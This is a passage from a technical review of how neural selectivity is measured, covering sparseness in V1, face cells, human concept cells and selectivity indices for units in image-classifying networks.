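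Pseudosparseness can't easily explain this result. A cell that responded at a similar level to every image would exceed half its maximum every time, which would raise the percentage. Most of the cells also responded strongly to at least one image, so the strong responses did not all come from a small group. Ordinary noise doesn't produce figures this low either. If the responses were only normally distributed noise around zero, about 4 percent would exceed half of the largest one.

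Tang and colleagues also report that an average cell responded above half its maximum to 0.49 percent of the images in one monkey and 0.41 percent in the other. As with on-off cells, these averages have to match the population figures, apart from rounding, because both calculations use the same threshold for each cell, count the same entries in the same table and divide by the same total. The match is therefore no evidence on whether lifetime and population sparseness are linked, though Tang and colleagues take it as a sign that they go together. The low percentages are still good evidence that strong responses are rare.

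The low percentage also reflects the large number of images. By the calculation above, cells with exponential responses would exceed half their maximum on about 1.6 percent of 2,250 images. The measured percentage is about a third of that, a substantial difference but smaller than a comparison with shorter experiments would suggest. Measuring fluorescence relative to baseline also removes steady background firing. The indicator is known to respond linearly between 10 and 150 spikes per second, so weaker responses may be less well represented.

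*Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* misreads Tang's figures. It describes Tang's values of 0.49 and 0.41 as "somewhat lower" than its own lifetime sparseness scores. But Tang's values are percentages of images, not scores from 0 to 1, so a lower value means a sparser cell. The paper also found that more cells responded significantly during active viewing than during passive viewing, and that lifetime sparseness was higher as well. These findings are compatible because, as the paper notes, the share of cells that respond to images in general is different from the share that respond to any one image.

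Tang and colleagues also tested how much information the rare strong responses carry. They trained a decoder, a program that predicts from the cells' activity which of the 2,250 images the monkey saw. Using all the responses, its accuracy was 54 percent for one monkey and 38 percent for the other, compared with 0.04 percent by chance. When they kept only the strongest 0.5 percent of responses and set the rest to zero, accuracy was still 28 and 21 percent. Removing only that strongest 0.5 percent cut accuracy by about half.

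The decoder also needed weaker responses, since it took the strongest 30 to 40 percent of responses to come within 1 percent of its full performance. Counting only the cells above half their maximum therefore leaves out activity that a decoder can use.

The decoder also gives some evidence on whether to correct for gain. When Tang and colleagues ranked responses relative to each cell's own maximum, they needed the top 1.5 percent to reach half of the full performance, compared with 0.5 percent when they ranked by absolute size. They suggest that relative ranking includes weak cells that add little but noise and excludes useful responses from strong cells. In this patch of V1, at least, normalization removes differences in gain that help make the responses informative.

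## Face cells: what a category label leaves out

Cells that prefer faces are the best-known category cells in the inferotemporal cortex. In macaques they cluster in small regions called face patches. The label "face cell" only means that a cell's average response was higher for one set of faces than for one set of other pictures, by a chosen margin. It doesn't specify which properties of a face drive the cell, what else drives it, or whether its preferences stay the same while the picture is on the screen.

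### How a cell earns the label

Researchers usually begin with a localizer, a brain scan that compares responses to faces with responses to other pictures. They lower electrodes into a region that responds more to faces, record from each cell while the subject views a screening set of pictures, and compute a selectivity index or a d′ for the cell. They call it a face cell if its score passes a cutoff.

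Laboratories compare faces with different categories when they locate face patches. Duyck, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, contrasted faces with headless bodies and body parts. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, contrasted faces with the average of hands, bodies, technological objects, and fruits and vegetables. A region that responded equally to faces and bodies, and weakly to everything else, would show no preference for faces in the first scan but a clear one in the second.

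Duyck and colleagues then required an index of at least 1/3, so a cell had to respond at least twice as strongly to faces as to bodies and fruits. They measured responses as increases over background firing, which makes the threshold easier to reach. Suppose a cell fires 10 spikes per second with no picture, 20 for faces, and 15 for bodies and fruits. The increases are 10 and 5, so the index is 1/3 and the cell passes. With the full rates, the index is 5/35, or 0.14, and the cell fails.

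Shi and colleagues instead accepted any cell whose d′ reached at least 0.2 in any 20-millisecond window between 80 and 140 milliseconds after the picture appeared. A d′ of 0.2 is a small difference. If the responses follow normal distributions, the chance that a random face evokes a stronger response than a random object is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That chance is 56 percent for a d′ of 0.2 and 76 percent for a d′ of 1, compared with 50 percent for a cell with no preference.

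In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024), Sharma, Vinken and colleagues set the cutoff at a d′ of 1 and put all units below it in a "nonface" group. The two laboratories would therefore classify a unit with a d′ of 0.5 differently, one as a face cell and the other as a nonface unit.

| Recordings | Pictures compared with faces | Cutoff | Units that pass |
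|---|---|---|---|
| Duyck and colleagues, middle and anterior patches | Bodies and fruits | Index of at least 1/3 | 173 of 234 (74%) |
| Shi and colleagues, middle lateral patch (ML) | 1,392 objects | Peak d′ of at least 0.2 | 54.5% of 310 |
| Shi and colleagues, anterior medial patch (AM) | 1,392 objects | Peak d′ of at least 0.2 | 51.6% of 153 |
| Sharma and colleagues, central inferotemporal cortex | 40 non-face pictures | d′ above 1 | 113 of 208 (54%) |
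| Sharma and colleagues, anterior inferotemporal cortex | 40 non-face pictures | d′ above 1 | 122 of 163 (75%) |

The percentages are a poor measure of how selective the cells are. About 54 percent pass a d′ cutoff of 0.2 in one data set and a cutoff of 1 in another. Differences in how the cells were recorded probably explain much of this. Shi's group used long probes that pick up many nearby cells, including some that respond weakly and some beyond the edge of the patch. Sharma's group pooled the spikes of several neighboring cells at each site, which can average out noise. Duyck's group went on to the main experiment when a cell appeared face-selective during screening, so their 74 percent is not an estimate for the whole patch.

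A significance test is an even weaker criterion. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* found that in image networks with random weights and no training, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in one layer responded significantly more to faces than to other images (p < 0.001).

A region's label doesn't necessarily apply to each of its cells either. Quian Quiroga, Boscaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex*, recorded 78 units in five patients with epilepsy while the patients viewed faces and places. Of the 43 units that responded, 19 responded only to faces, 7 only to places and 17 to both. Responses to faces were no stronger than responses to places, so the region's preference for faces came from the larger number of units that responded to them. The experiment included no other categories,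 so the units that responded only to faces may also respond to things that weren't tested.

Eleven of the 36 responses to faces were drops in firing. A rule that requires higher firing to faces would miss these cells, and Duyck's group excluded suppressed cells from the start. The share of face-selective cells also varies between regions. *Fast face-selective responses in prefrontal face patches of the macaque* (2025), based on 2,459 neurons, reports smaller fractions in the frontal face patches than in the anterior inferotemporal cortex.

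### Specialized code or general code

One explanation of face cells is that they belong to a system specialized for faces, which first detects whether a picture contains a face and analyzes facial features in detail only if one is present. Two findings support this explanation. People tell parts of a face apart best when the parts appear within a whole, upright face, and electrical stimulation of face patches distorts the perception of faces but not of other objects.

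In the rival explanation, the cortex represents all objects with a common set of visual features, and a face cell is tuned to features that happen to be frequent in faces. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* describes this possibility for both faces and scenes. Preferences for each could emerge as different parts of one feature space suited to telling all kinds of objects apart.

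A simple model makes the general code testable. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives its formula for faces:

r = c·f + c₀

Here r is the cell's response, f is a list of the picture's features, c is a list of weights and c₀ is a constant. The weights define the cell's preferred axis, the direction in feature space along which its response rises fastest. Changes at right angles to this axis do not affect the response. To describe a code for objects in general, researchers take f from a late layer of an artificial network trained to classify images.

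Suppose there are only two features, roundness and dark spots, and a cell's response is 5 + 4 × roundness + 2 × spots. If the average object scores 0 on both features and the average face scores 2 on both, the cell's mean responses are 5 to objects and 17 to faces. Its index is 12/22, or 0.55, so it easily passes as a face cell, although its formula has no term for faces. If the formula is right, fitting the weights on clocks and chairs should give the same axis as fitting them on faces.

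Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) argued for the general code in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*. According to Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, it showed that features that apply to non-face objects can predict a cell's preference for faces. Sharma's group then used the same approach to study face pareidolia, the illusion of seeing a face in an object such as toast. They fitted a model to each recording site using only its responses to 140 pictures without real or illusory faces. The features came from an image network trained without a face category, although some of its training pictures contained faces.

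From this fit, they predicted how much more each site would respond to 100 pictures with an illusory face than to 100 matched pictures of the same kinds of object without one. Predicted and measured preferences correlated at 0.71 across 171 sites in the central inferotemporal cortex and at 0.76 across 95 sites in the anterior part. The predicted preference for illusory faces also correlated with the measured preference for real faces, at 0.68 in the central part and 0.56 in the anterior part.

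This is good evidence that general features do much to determine which sites prefer face-like pictures and how strongly. But the correlations concern differences between category averages. A site could prefer faces because of general features and still use a separate code to distinguish one face from another.

### Fitting the axis twice

Shi and colleagues looked for such a separate code by fitting each cell's preferred axis once on objects and once on faces. In the main experiment, a macaque viewed 1,525 photographs of human faces and 1,392 pictures of other objects, each for 150 milliseconds. The features were 60 dimensions derived from a late layer of AlexNet, an image-classification network. The main analysis used the 151 of 563 units recorded in ML that passed the d′ cutoff and whose axes both predicted responses to pictures left out of the fit.

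A cell with a single axis should have the same weights in both fits, apart from noise. But across the 151 cells, the weights from the two fits correlated at only 0.16 on the first dimension and −0.07 on the second. Neither the face axis nor the object axis explained any of the variation in a cell's responses to the other category. The object axes mostly pointed toward the part of the space where faces lie, as the general code predicts for cells that prefer faces, but the face axes pointed in many directions.

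Shi and colleagues tested whether distance alone could explain this result. Faces lie far from most objects in this space, so a line fitted to one set might fail on the other even if the cell had only one axis. They repeated the analysis on the 126 most face-selective units in the AlexNet layer itself, which have a single axis by construction. The face and object axes of these units were correlated, so distance alone does not explain the result in the brain cells.

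These fits used responses averaged over the period from 50 to 220 milliseconds after the picture appeared. When Shi and colleagues fitted the axes again in 20-millisecond windows, the face and object axes were positively correlated between 50 and 100 milliseconds. After about 100 milliseconds, the correlation became negative, and in 62 percent of the ML cells the face axis clearly reversed in the first two dimensions. In AM, the face axis reversed in 57 percent of cells, somewhat later. The object axes hardly changed. The near-zero correlations in the averaged data therefore probably come from combining the early positive correlation with the later negative one.

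For the invented cell above, a rounder clock would evoke a stronger response throughout, while a rounder face would evoke a stronger response at 90 milliseconds and a weaker one at 130.

The reversal also brought new tuning to finer differences between faces. Shi and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct faces from the cells' activity. Early responses gave the best reconstructions when the decoders used only a few cells, but later responses did better with many cells. A decoder trained on one period failed completely on the other. The 100 most effective objects evoked 1.29 times the average response of the 100 least effective faces, yet only the faces produced a change of axis, so strong firing alone did not cause it.

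These results are evidence against a single fixed axis for most of the cells, at least in AlexNet's features. They also explain how both sides of the debate could find support, since the cells use a general code at first and a different one for faces afterward. Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the debate is resolved seems too strong, because many cells outside the face patches also changed axis for their own preferred stimuli, though less strongly and less consistently. The switch may therefore be a general operation of the inferotemporal cortex that is most pronounced in face patches. In that case, the late code in face patches would be specific to faces only because the cells there prefer faces.

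The mechanism and the purpose are also uncertain. The reversal happens later in AM than in ML, which suggests that feedback from AM does not cause it in ML, and Shi's group favors local circuits as the cause. But Doris Tsao, the senior researcher, told The Transmitter (*Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate*, 2026) that they "don't have clinching evidence". In the same article, the cognitive psychologist Johannes Fahrenfort questions whether the switch is from detecting faces to discriminating them. It could also reflect a change in perceptual organization or conscious experience.

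A cell's selectivity score depends on the response window. One laboratory measuring from 50 to 100 milliseconds and another measuring from 120 to 170 could both correctly report opposite preferences among faces in the same cell. The population's response to faces also became sparser around the time of the reversal.

### Responses without a face

Screening sets usually show one object at a time on a plain background, which hides any influence of the surroundings. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, recorded from ML in two macaques. When pictures were shown in isolation, these sites responded like typical face cells. Their average index for faces against other pictures was 0.63 in one animal and 0.64 in the other, and they responded only weakly to bodies.

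They then showed large natural scenes and shifted each one between presentations, so that different parts fell on the small area of the visual field the sites respond to. The sites responded to visible faces and also to faces covered by an object, a mask or a paper bag. Responses to covered faces began to exceed those to the rest of the picture at 119 milliseconds in one monkey and 139 in the other, compared with 92 and 97 for visible faces.

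To test whether the body was responsible, Arcaro and colleagues pasted the same object above a body and elsewhere in a scene. The object evoked a stronger response above the body. When they rotated headless bodies, the response was strongest when the missing head would have fallen in the sites' preferred area, so the cells were not simply responding to a body below. The feet also evoked a response, especially when the body was upside down. If a face was visible, adding a body made no difference. Each test used 7 to 15 pictures and pooled the sites in each animal, so the evidence is stronger for the patch than for individual cells.

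Pictures of illusory faces also test the label, because they contain face-like parts but no actual face. Sharma and colleagues found that face units responded more to these pictures than to matched objects, with an average d′ of 0.30 in the central inferotemporal cortex and 0.53 in the anterior part. But the units and human viewers relied on different parts of the picture. People's ratings of how easily they could see a face explained about 0 percent of the variation in the units' responses to these pictures in the central part and about 2 percent in the anterior part.

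Sharma's group then cut the pictures into quarters to separate the parts from their arrangement. The table shows how much of the original d′ remained for the units' responses and for human ratings.

| Picture | Central units | Anterior units | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters shuffled | 37% | 57% | 15.4% |
| Only the quarters with the "eyes" | 75% | 78% | 15.5% |

Human viewers need the arrangement of two eyes above a mouth to see a face in these pictures, but the units' responses depend mostly on the parts that serve as eyes. In isolation, those parts are holes, knobs or other round shapes. The label "face cell" therefore accurately describes a unit's average preference but poorly describes what it detects here.

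The effect is small compared with the response to real faces. *Comparing visual responses in frontal versus temporal cortex macaque face patch neurons* reports only weak responses to illusory faces in all the cells tested, which is compatible with a d′ of 0.30 or 0.53. In humans, *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* found that the fusiform face area, a face-selective region, responded more to illusory faces, cartoon faces and isolated eyes than to objects. That experiment measured the region's overall response, so it can't show which cells were responsible.

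Cells that respond to an illusory face don't necessarily process it like a real one. Shi and colleagues devised a score that measures the change of axis for a single picture. It compares the pattern of activity across the cells at 60 to 80 milliseconds with the pattern at 100 to 120. The change was robust for human and monkey faces, variable for dog faces and weaker for illusory faces. Tsao predicts that the change will occur when the viewer sees a face in the picture. Her group hopes to test this by training macaques to report what they see.

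### Sharpness that belongs to the cell

All of these tests vary the stimuli, but part of a cell's selectivity may depend little on which stimuli are used. The main evidence is Zhivago and Arun's finding that individual cells have a general tendency toward sharp or broad tuning. If a cell's tuning depended only on how well a picture matched its preferred features, the cell could be sharply tuned around one shape and broadly tuned around another.

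They tested 99 inferotemporal cells on eight silhouettes, including a camel, a face and a jug. They also paired the silhouettes and made a series for each pair, with nine intermediate shapes that gradually turned one silhouette into the other. Across cells, S for one series correlated at 0.70 with S for another. S for the eight original silhouettes correlated at 0.90 with each cell's highest S on any series, even after the researchers removed that series' two silhouettes from the comparison. In a separate test of 28 cells, S for 80 shapes correlated at 0.68 with S for 480 textures.

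Sharply tuned cells ranked the silhouettes more consistently across changes of size than broadly tuned cells did (r = 0.55, or 0.31 after correcting for the reliability of the cells' responses).

Some of this agreement could come from the score itself, because a high background rate lowers a cell's S on every stimulus set. Subtracting the background lowered the correlation for silhouettes from 0.90 to 0.78 and the correlation between shapes and textures from 0.68 to 0.42. Noise could also inflate the agreement, because it raises S most in cells that fire rarely. However, S was not significantly related to a cell's maximum firing rate (r = 0.14), and a measure based on the number of effective stimuli also gave positive, though smaller, correlations (0.42 and 0.47).

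An earlier experiment by Kayaert and colleagues (2005) found no clear relation between how strongly curvature and aspect ratio affected a cell's responses. Zhivago and Arun suggest that changes in aspect ratio may have affected the responses too little for a relation to show. Nobody has tested the same cells on both kinds of stimuli, so the evidence suggests that cells have a characteristic sharpness but doesn't establish that it holds for every feature.

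If the result also holds in face patches, a cell that responds to very few faces may be just as selective among textures. Researchers would need to test the cell on images unrelated to faces before attributing its selectivity to a special role in recognizing faces.

General sharpness can also determine whether a cell gets the label at all. A sharply tuned cell that responds equally to 3 of 100 faces and to nothing else would have an index of 1, the maximum, but a d′ of only 0.25 because its responses to faces vary so much. A broadly tuned cell that averages 12 spikes per second for faces and 10 for objects, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for each, would have an index of only 0.09 but a d′ of 1.33. An index cutoff of 1/3 would select the sharp cell and reject the broad one, while a d′ cutoff of 1 would do the opposite.

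## Concept cells: inferring rare responses from a small test

Face cells respond often enough for an ordinary experiment to map their preferences. Some cells in the human medial temporal lobe respond so rarely that the same experiment may catch only one or two responses from each. This region lies deeper in the brain, includes the hippocampus and the amygdala, and is central to memory. Many of these cells fire to one person or place across very different pictures, and some also fire to the written name. Researchers call them concept cells, and *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes what they encode as the building blocks of memories of events. A test with about 100 pictures can't show that each cell has only one concept, even though the name suggests it.

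### The recordings

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. In 21 sessions, they recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single cells and 650 were multi-units, the combined signals of cells that the researchers could not separate.

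Each patient first saw an average of 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures evoked a response, then showed the patient three to eight different views of each of those pictures' subjects, for an average of 89 pictures of 14 subjects. A response had to contain at least two spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and to exceed the average baseline by five standard deviations.

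In these second sessions, 132 of the 993 units responded to at least one picture. One cell in the hippocampus responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and to none of the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name.

To test whether a unit responded to a subject and not just to one particular picture of it, the researchers measured how well the unit's responses separated all the views of that subject from the other pictures. The unit passed if its responses separated these views better than they separated each of 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed. Eight of the 132 responded to a person and to that person's name but to no other name.

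### One cell per concept?

A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical cell that responds to only one concept, such as one's grandmother. Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected this interpretation of their results. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different subjects. The sessions also tested only a tiny part of what a patient could recognize, so if each cell responded to a single concept, the researchers should hardly ever have found that concept.

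Later recordings, which Florian Mormann and colleagues published in 2008, allow a rough calculation for this last argument. Patients saw an average of 97 pictures, and 175 of 1,194 hippocampal units responded to at least one. If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each unit responds to just one of them, and the pictures are a random sample of those objects, then only about 4 to 12 units should have responded.

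In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) estimated how many concepts a cell responds to, using 1,425 units from 34 sessions. For each session, they calculated how probable the results would be if the units responded to various fractions of all stimuli. The average estimate was 0.54 percent of stimuli. If a person can recognize 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each cell would respond to about 50 to 150 of them. The estimate also implies that a typical picture activates about 5 million of the roughly one billion cells in the region.

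The calculation assumes that all units respond to the same fraction of stimuli, but one of the paper's own checks casts doubt on this. If every unit responded to 0.54 percent of stimuli, a typical session should have had 15.9 responsive units, but the real average was 7.9. The number of pictures that evoked a response, 16.4, was close to the predicted 17.9. Waydo and colleagues did not expect an exact match because sessions varied in size, but finding only half the predicted number of responsive units suggests that a minority of the units gave most of the responses.

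Some researchers still defend the grandmother-cell idea. *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites as evidence cells that responded to pictures of one person and to that person's written and spoken name. One of these cells fired for Oprah Winfrey and, more weakly, for Whoopi Goldberg. The Jennifer Aniston cell also turned out to respond to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in a television series. Both results are consistent with a cell that responds to several related concepts or takes part in a memory involving both people.

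### The chance of seeing a response

Suppose that a unit responds to a fraction p of all the stimuli that a researcher might show. This is its firing density, which Waydo's group calls "sparseness". The chance that a random stimulus evokes no response is 1 − p. If the researcher shows n stimuli and they are independent random choices, the chance that none evokes a response is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one response is therefore

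P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A unit with a firing density of 0.1 percent has only a 9.5 percent chance of responding to at least one of 100 pictures. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 3,000 pictures.

A single response also gives only a rough estimate of p. If a unit chosen in advance responds to exactly one of 100 pictures, the 95 percent confidence interval for its firing density runs from about 0.03 to 5.4 percent. In a person who recognizes 10,000 things, the unit could respond to anywhere from about three to more than 500 of them.

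More pictures help only if they are separate tests. Seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston count as one test of whether a cell responds to her. *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* (2026) used 500 images in each of two tasks to test cells in the amygdala and hippocampus. With 500 independent images, the chance of detecting a unit with a density of 0.1 percent would be 39 percent. But in one task the images came from 50 object categories. If a cell responded to whole categories, there would be only 50 tests and the chance would be 5 percent.

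Related pictures seem to evoke related responses. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) recorded 4,917 units while patients viewed ten pictures from each of ten categories. A decoder trained on the units' activity could identify the category of pictures not used in its training.

### Two populations of cells

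The records of a thousand units together can show how firing densities vary, even though one unit's record is nearly uninformative. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, counted how many of Mormann's units responded to no pictures, one picture, two pictures and so on. They compared a model in which all units have the same density with one in which two groups have different densities. In the best fit for the hippocampus, 7 percent of cells responded to 2.6 percent of stimuli and the other 93 percent responded to 0.1 percent.

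The table compares the recorded hippocampal units with the numbers each model predicts for 97 pictures. The last column gives the predictions of an alternative model in which densities vary continuously from cell to cell, following a gamma distribution.

| Pictures evoking a response | Units recorded | One density | Two populations | Continuous range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,014 | 1,019 |
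| 1 | 113 | 235 | 115 | 107 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 26 | 37 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 18 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0 | 21 | 15 |

A single density fits the data poorly because it predicts too few units that never respond and almost none that respond to four or more pictures.

By the detection formula, a cell in the more active group has a 93 percent chance of responding to at least one of 100 pictures, and a cell in the quiet group has a 9.5 percent chance. Out of 1,000 cells, about 65 of the 70 active ones and about 89 of the 930 quiet ones would respond. The active group therefore makes up 42 percent of the cells observed to respond, although it is only 7 percent of all cells.

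A second response is much more informative than the first. Under this model, a cell that responds to exactly one of 100 pictures has an 86 percent chance of belonging to the quiet majority, but a cell that responds to two has an 81 percent chance of belonging to the active minority.

### Bias toward responsive cells

Researchers often report selectivity only for the cells that responded. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, units respond on average to 1 to 3 percent of the pictures. The responsive hippocampal units in Mormann's data fit this range, at 1.8 percent, but the average over all recorded units is only 0.26 percent.

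Even 1.8 percent is too high for the responsive units. Each unit entered the group because it responded at least once, so the group includes cells that happened to respond during the test but would respond to almost nothing else. The two-population model predicts that the same units would respond to about 1.2 percent of a new set of pictures. The continuous model gives the same figure, so the correction does not depend on there being two distinct populations.

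The calculation leaves out silent cells because electrodes miss them. Waydo and colleagues cite an estimate that 120 to 140 cells lie within range of a bundle of four fine wires in one part of the hippocampus, yet researchers typically identify one to five units per electrode. If there were ten times as many cells as the recordings detected, the active group would shrink from 7 percent of cells to 0.7 percent, and the average density of the rest would fall from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent. The active group's density would hardly change, because its cells respond often enough to be detected.

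The estimate could also need correcting upward, because some recorded cells may have nothing to do with recognizing objects and shouldn't count as highly selective just because they responded to no picture. When Waydo's group left out half of the unresponsive units, their estimate rose from 0.54 to 0.9 percent.

### Bias from stimuli chosen to work

The pictures are not a random sample either. Researchers interview the patients and include pictures of their relatives, friends and favorite celebrities. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* explains that they do this because familiar subjects tend to trigger responses. A firing density measured with such pictures probably overestimates the density for everything the patient could recognize. Waydo's group treats its estimate as an upper bound for this reason and because of the silent cells.

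Testing only pictures that evoked responses in an earlier session has a larger effect. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, screened 100 to 150 pictures and kept up to 12 that evoked responses. Of 1,415 units, 339 (24 percent) then responded to at least one of these pictures. Magyar and Collins's hippocampal model would predict about 3 percent for 12 randomly chosen pictures. The comparison is rough because Niediek's units also came from the amygdala and the parahippocampal cortex, but preselection is the obvious reason for most of the difference.

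Niediek's group removed the 25 units that responded to more than one picture, so the remaining 314 each responded to exactly one. Of these, 86 also responded to the written name and were counted as concept cells. Such a small test can't exclude broader cells, because a cell with a density of 2.6 percent that responds to one of 12 pictures has a 75 percent chance of not responding to any of the other 11, if those were chosen without regard to what the cell responds to. Niediek and colleagues point out that the small test also misses concept cells, since any unresponsive unit might have qualified if they had shown its preferred concept.

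Preselection was reasonable for a study meant to follow cells with known preferences through learning and sleep. The patients learned a story built from the chosen pictures and then recalled it. In the five seconds before each picture reappeared, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more if the patient was recalling the cells' preferred subject. This is good evidence that the cells respond to more than a picture's appearance, but it doesn't show how many other subjects would also make them fire more.

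### Objections to the model

The gamma distribution fits the hippocampal counts about as well as the two-group model, with two parameters instead of three, but it puts the typical cell's density at about 0.02 percent rather than 0.1 percent. Magyar and Collins acknowledge that their method can't separate groups with similar densities, and that the figure for the quiet group is an average. The safer conclusion is that a few cells respond to a few percent of the stimuli and most respond to far fewer. Even the two-group model fits the parahippocampal counts poorly.

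Many of the units were also multi-units, which respond whenever any of their cells does. When Magyar and Collins assumed that about two-thirds of the units contained two cells each, the active group fell to 4 percent of cells and the quiet group's density to 0.06 percent.

The two groups may reflect the choice of stimuli rather than two kinds of cell. A cell that is almost silent for famous people might respond to many pieces of music, while a cell that is active for famous people might not respond to music, so a test with music would group the same cells differently.

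The model also treats every response as all or nothing, so the estimated density depends on the threshold for counting a response. When Waydo's group lowered the threshold from five standard deviations to three, the estimate rose from 0.54 to 1.2 percent. In *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2025), researchers analyzed each cell's spikes during the experiment and chose new pictures by how close in meaning they were to the ones that had evoked responses. Concept cells' responses were graded by closeness in meaning, most steeply in the hippocampus. This method makes use of preselection by looking for additional responses where they are most likely. If a cell's response fades gradually with distance in meaning, there is no exact number of concepts it responds to.

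Some selective cells may not encode concepts. *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* (2025) describes cells in the human amygdala and hippocampus that respond to groups of faces regardless of whose they are. If a test included only one face from such a group, the cell could be mistaken for a concept cell. Showing different views of the person and their written name helps to distinguish the two.

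The Treves-Rolls ratio a needs no threshold, but when strong responses are this rare, it reflects the cell's weak firing almost entirely. Suppose a cell's responses to most stimuli average 1 spike per second with a standard deviation of 1.4, and one stimulus in a thousand evokes 10 spikes per second. Its a is 0.33, and would be 0.34 without the strong responses. Magyar and Collins argue that this could explain why Rolls and Treves reported an average a of 0.34 for cells in the macaque hippocampus, which seems to contradict the very low densities in humans.

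Nor can the density alone decide whether each cell has just one concept. As Magyar and Collins show, it depends on two unknown numbers:

firing density = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / total concepts

If a person has a million concepts, including memories of particular events, a density of 0.06 percent means that the number of concepts per cell times the number active at once is 600. Each cell could take part in 600 concepts, with one active at a time, or in a single concept, with every picture activating 600 related ones. In the second case, a cell that fires for Jennifer Aniston might encode one remembered episode of her television series.

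## Class-selective neurons in artificial networks: rival indices and causal tests

A short recording reveals little about a brain cell that rarely responds. Artificial networks remove most of this problem, because researchers can record every unit without noise on hundreds of thousands of images. They can also delete a unit, or retrain the network to make its units less selective. This lets them test whether a unit is selective separately from whether the network depends on that selectivity.

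Most early work was on image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier's final layer has one unit for each class and is selective by design, so the debate is about the hidden layers before it.

### An index borrowed from neuroscience

Morcos and colleagues adapted their selectivity index from studies of how single brain cells respond to the orientation, motion and category of visual stimuli. Their version compares a unit's response to its best class with its response to all the others. It gives a low score to a unit that has some information about many classes.

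An invented example with ten equally common classes shows how much information the index can miss. Suppose one unit responds with 1 to every image of the first class, 2 to every image of the second, and so on up to 10. Its best class averages 10 and the others average 5, so its index is 5/15, or 0.33. Yet its response identifies the class of every image, which provides log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of information. A second unit responds with 1 to one class and 0 to the other nine. Its index is 1, but it only separates that class from the rest, which provides 0.47 bits.

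Mutual information measures how many bits of information a unit's response carries about the class. Morcos and colleagues compared networks trained with and without batch normalization, a common technique that keeps each unit's activations in a standard range during training. Units in the networks trained with it scored lower on the selectivity index but had more mutual information with the class.

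### Detectors that miss most of the objects

Other researchers scored units by their strongest responses instead of their averages. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) take the N images that activate a unit most, up to 100, and count the number of classes, M, needed to cover a set share of the total activation. Their index is (N − M)/(N − 1). It is 1 if one class is enough and falls slowly as more are needed. With 100 images, a unit that needs five classes still scores 0.96.

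Zhou and colleagues (2015) used a simpler rule. They called a unit an object detector if more than 75 percent of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same thing. This percentage is the unit's precision with the threshold set just below the 60th image's activation.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several of these measures to the same units. They ran AlexNet on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes and kept the 721,536 that the network classified correctly. They scored 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers. In the last of these layers, 1,487 units had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

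One unit scored high on both measures of selectivity for monarch butterflies, with an index of 0.92 and a precision of 0.98 (59 of its top 60 images showed monarchs). Those 59 were only 5 percent of the 1,241 monarchs in the test set, and 72 monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. Lowering the activation threshold catches more monarchs but also lets in many more images of other things. At the threshold that best separated monarchs from other images, about 99 percent of the images that passed showed something else.

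That last figure sounds worse than it is, because monarchs made up only 0.17 percent of the images. With a category that rare, even a few false alarms per hundred images far outnumber the correct detections. A fairer summary is informedness, which is recall minus the share of other images that pass the threshold. The butterfly unit's informedness was 0.82, which means it would classify 91 percent of images correctly in a test with equal numbers of monarchs and other images. The unit carries a lot of information about monarchs, but nobody could use it alone to find them in a large collection.

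The index and precision can also give contradictory results. The table adapts a demonstration by Gale and colleagues to three invented units and 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes. The last column shows the share of butterfly images that evoke a stronger response than every non-butterfly image.

| Response to butterflies | Response to other images | Selectivity index | Precision in the top 60 | Recall without false alarms |
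|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to all | 0.8 to all | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to one image, 0 to the rest | 0 to all | 1 | About 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 to all | 0 to all | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first unit separates butterflies perfectly, but its index is close to zero because it responds strongly to everything. Subtracting its background of 0.8 would raise the index to 1. The second unit has the maximum index because of a single image. Its top 60 consists of that image and 59 others chosen at random from those that evoke no response, so its precision is about 0.1.

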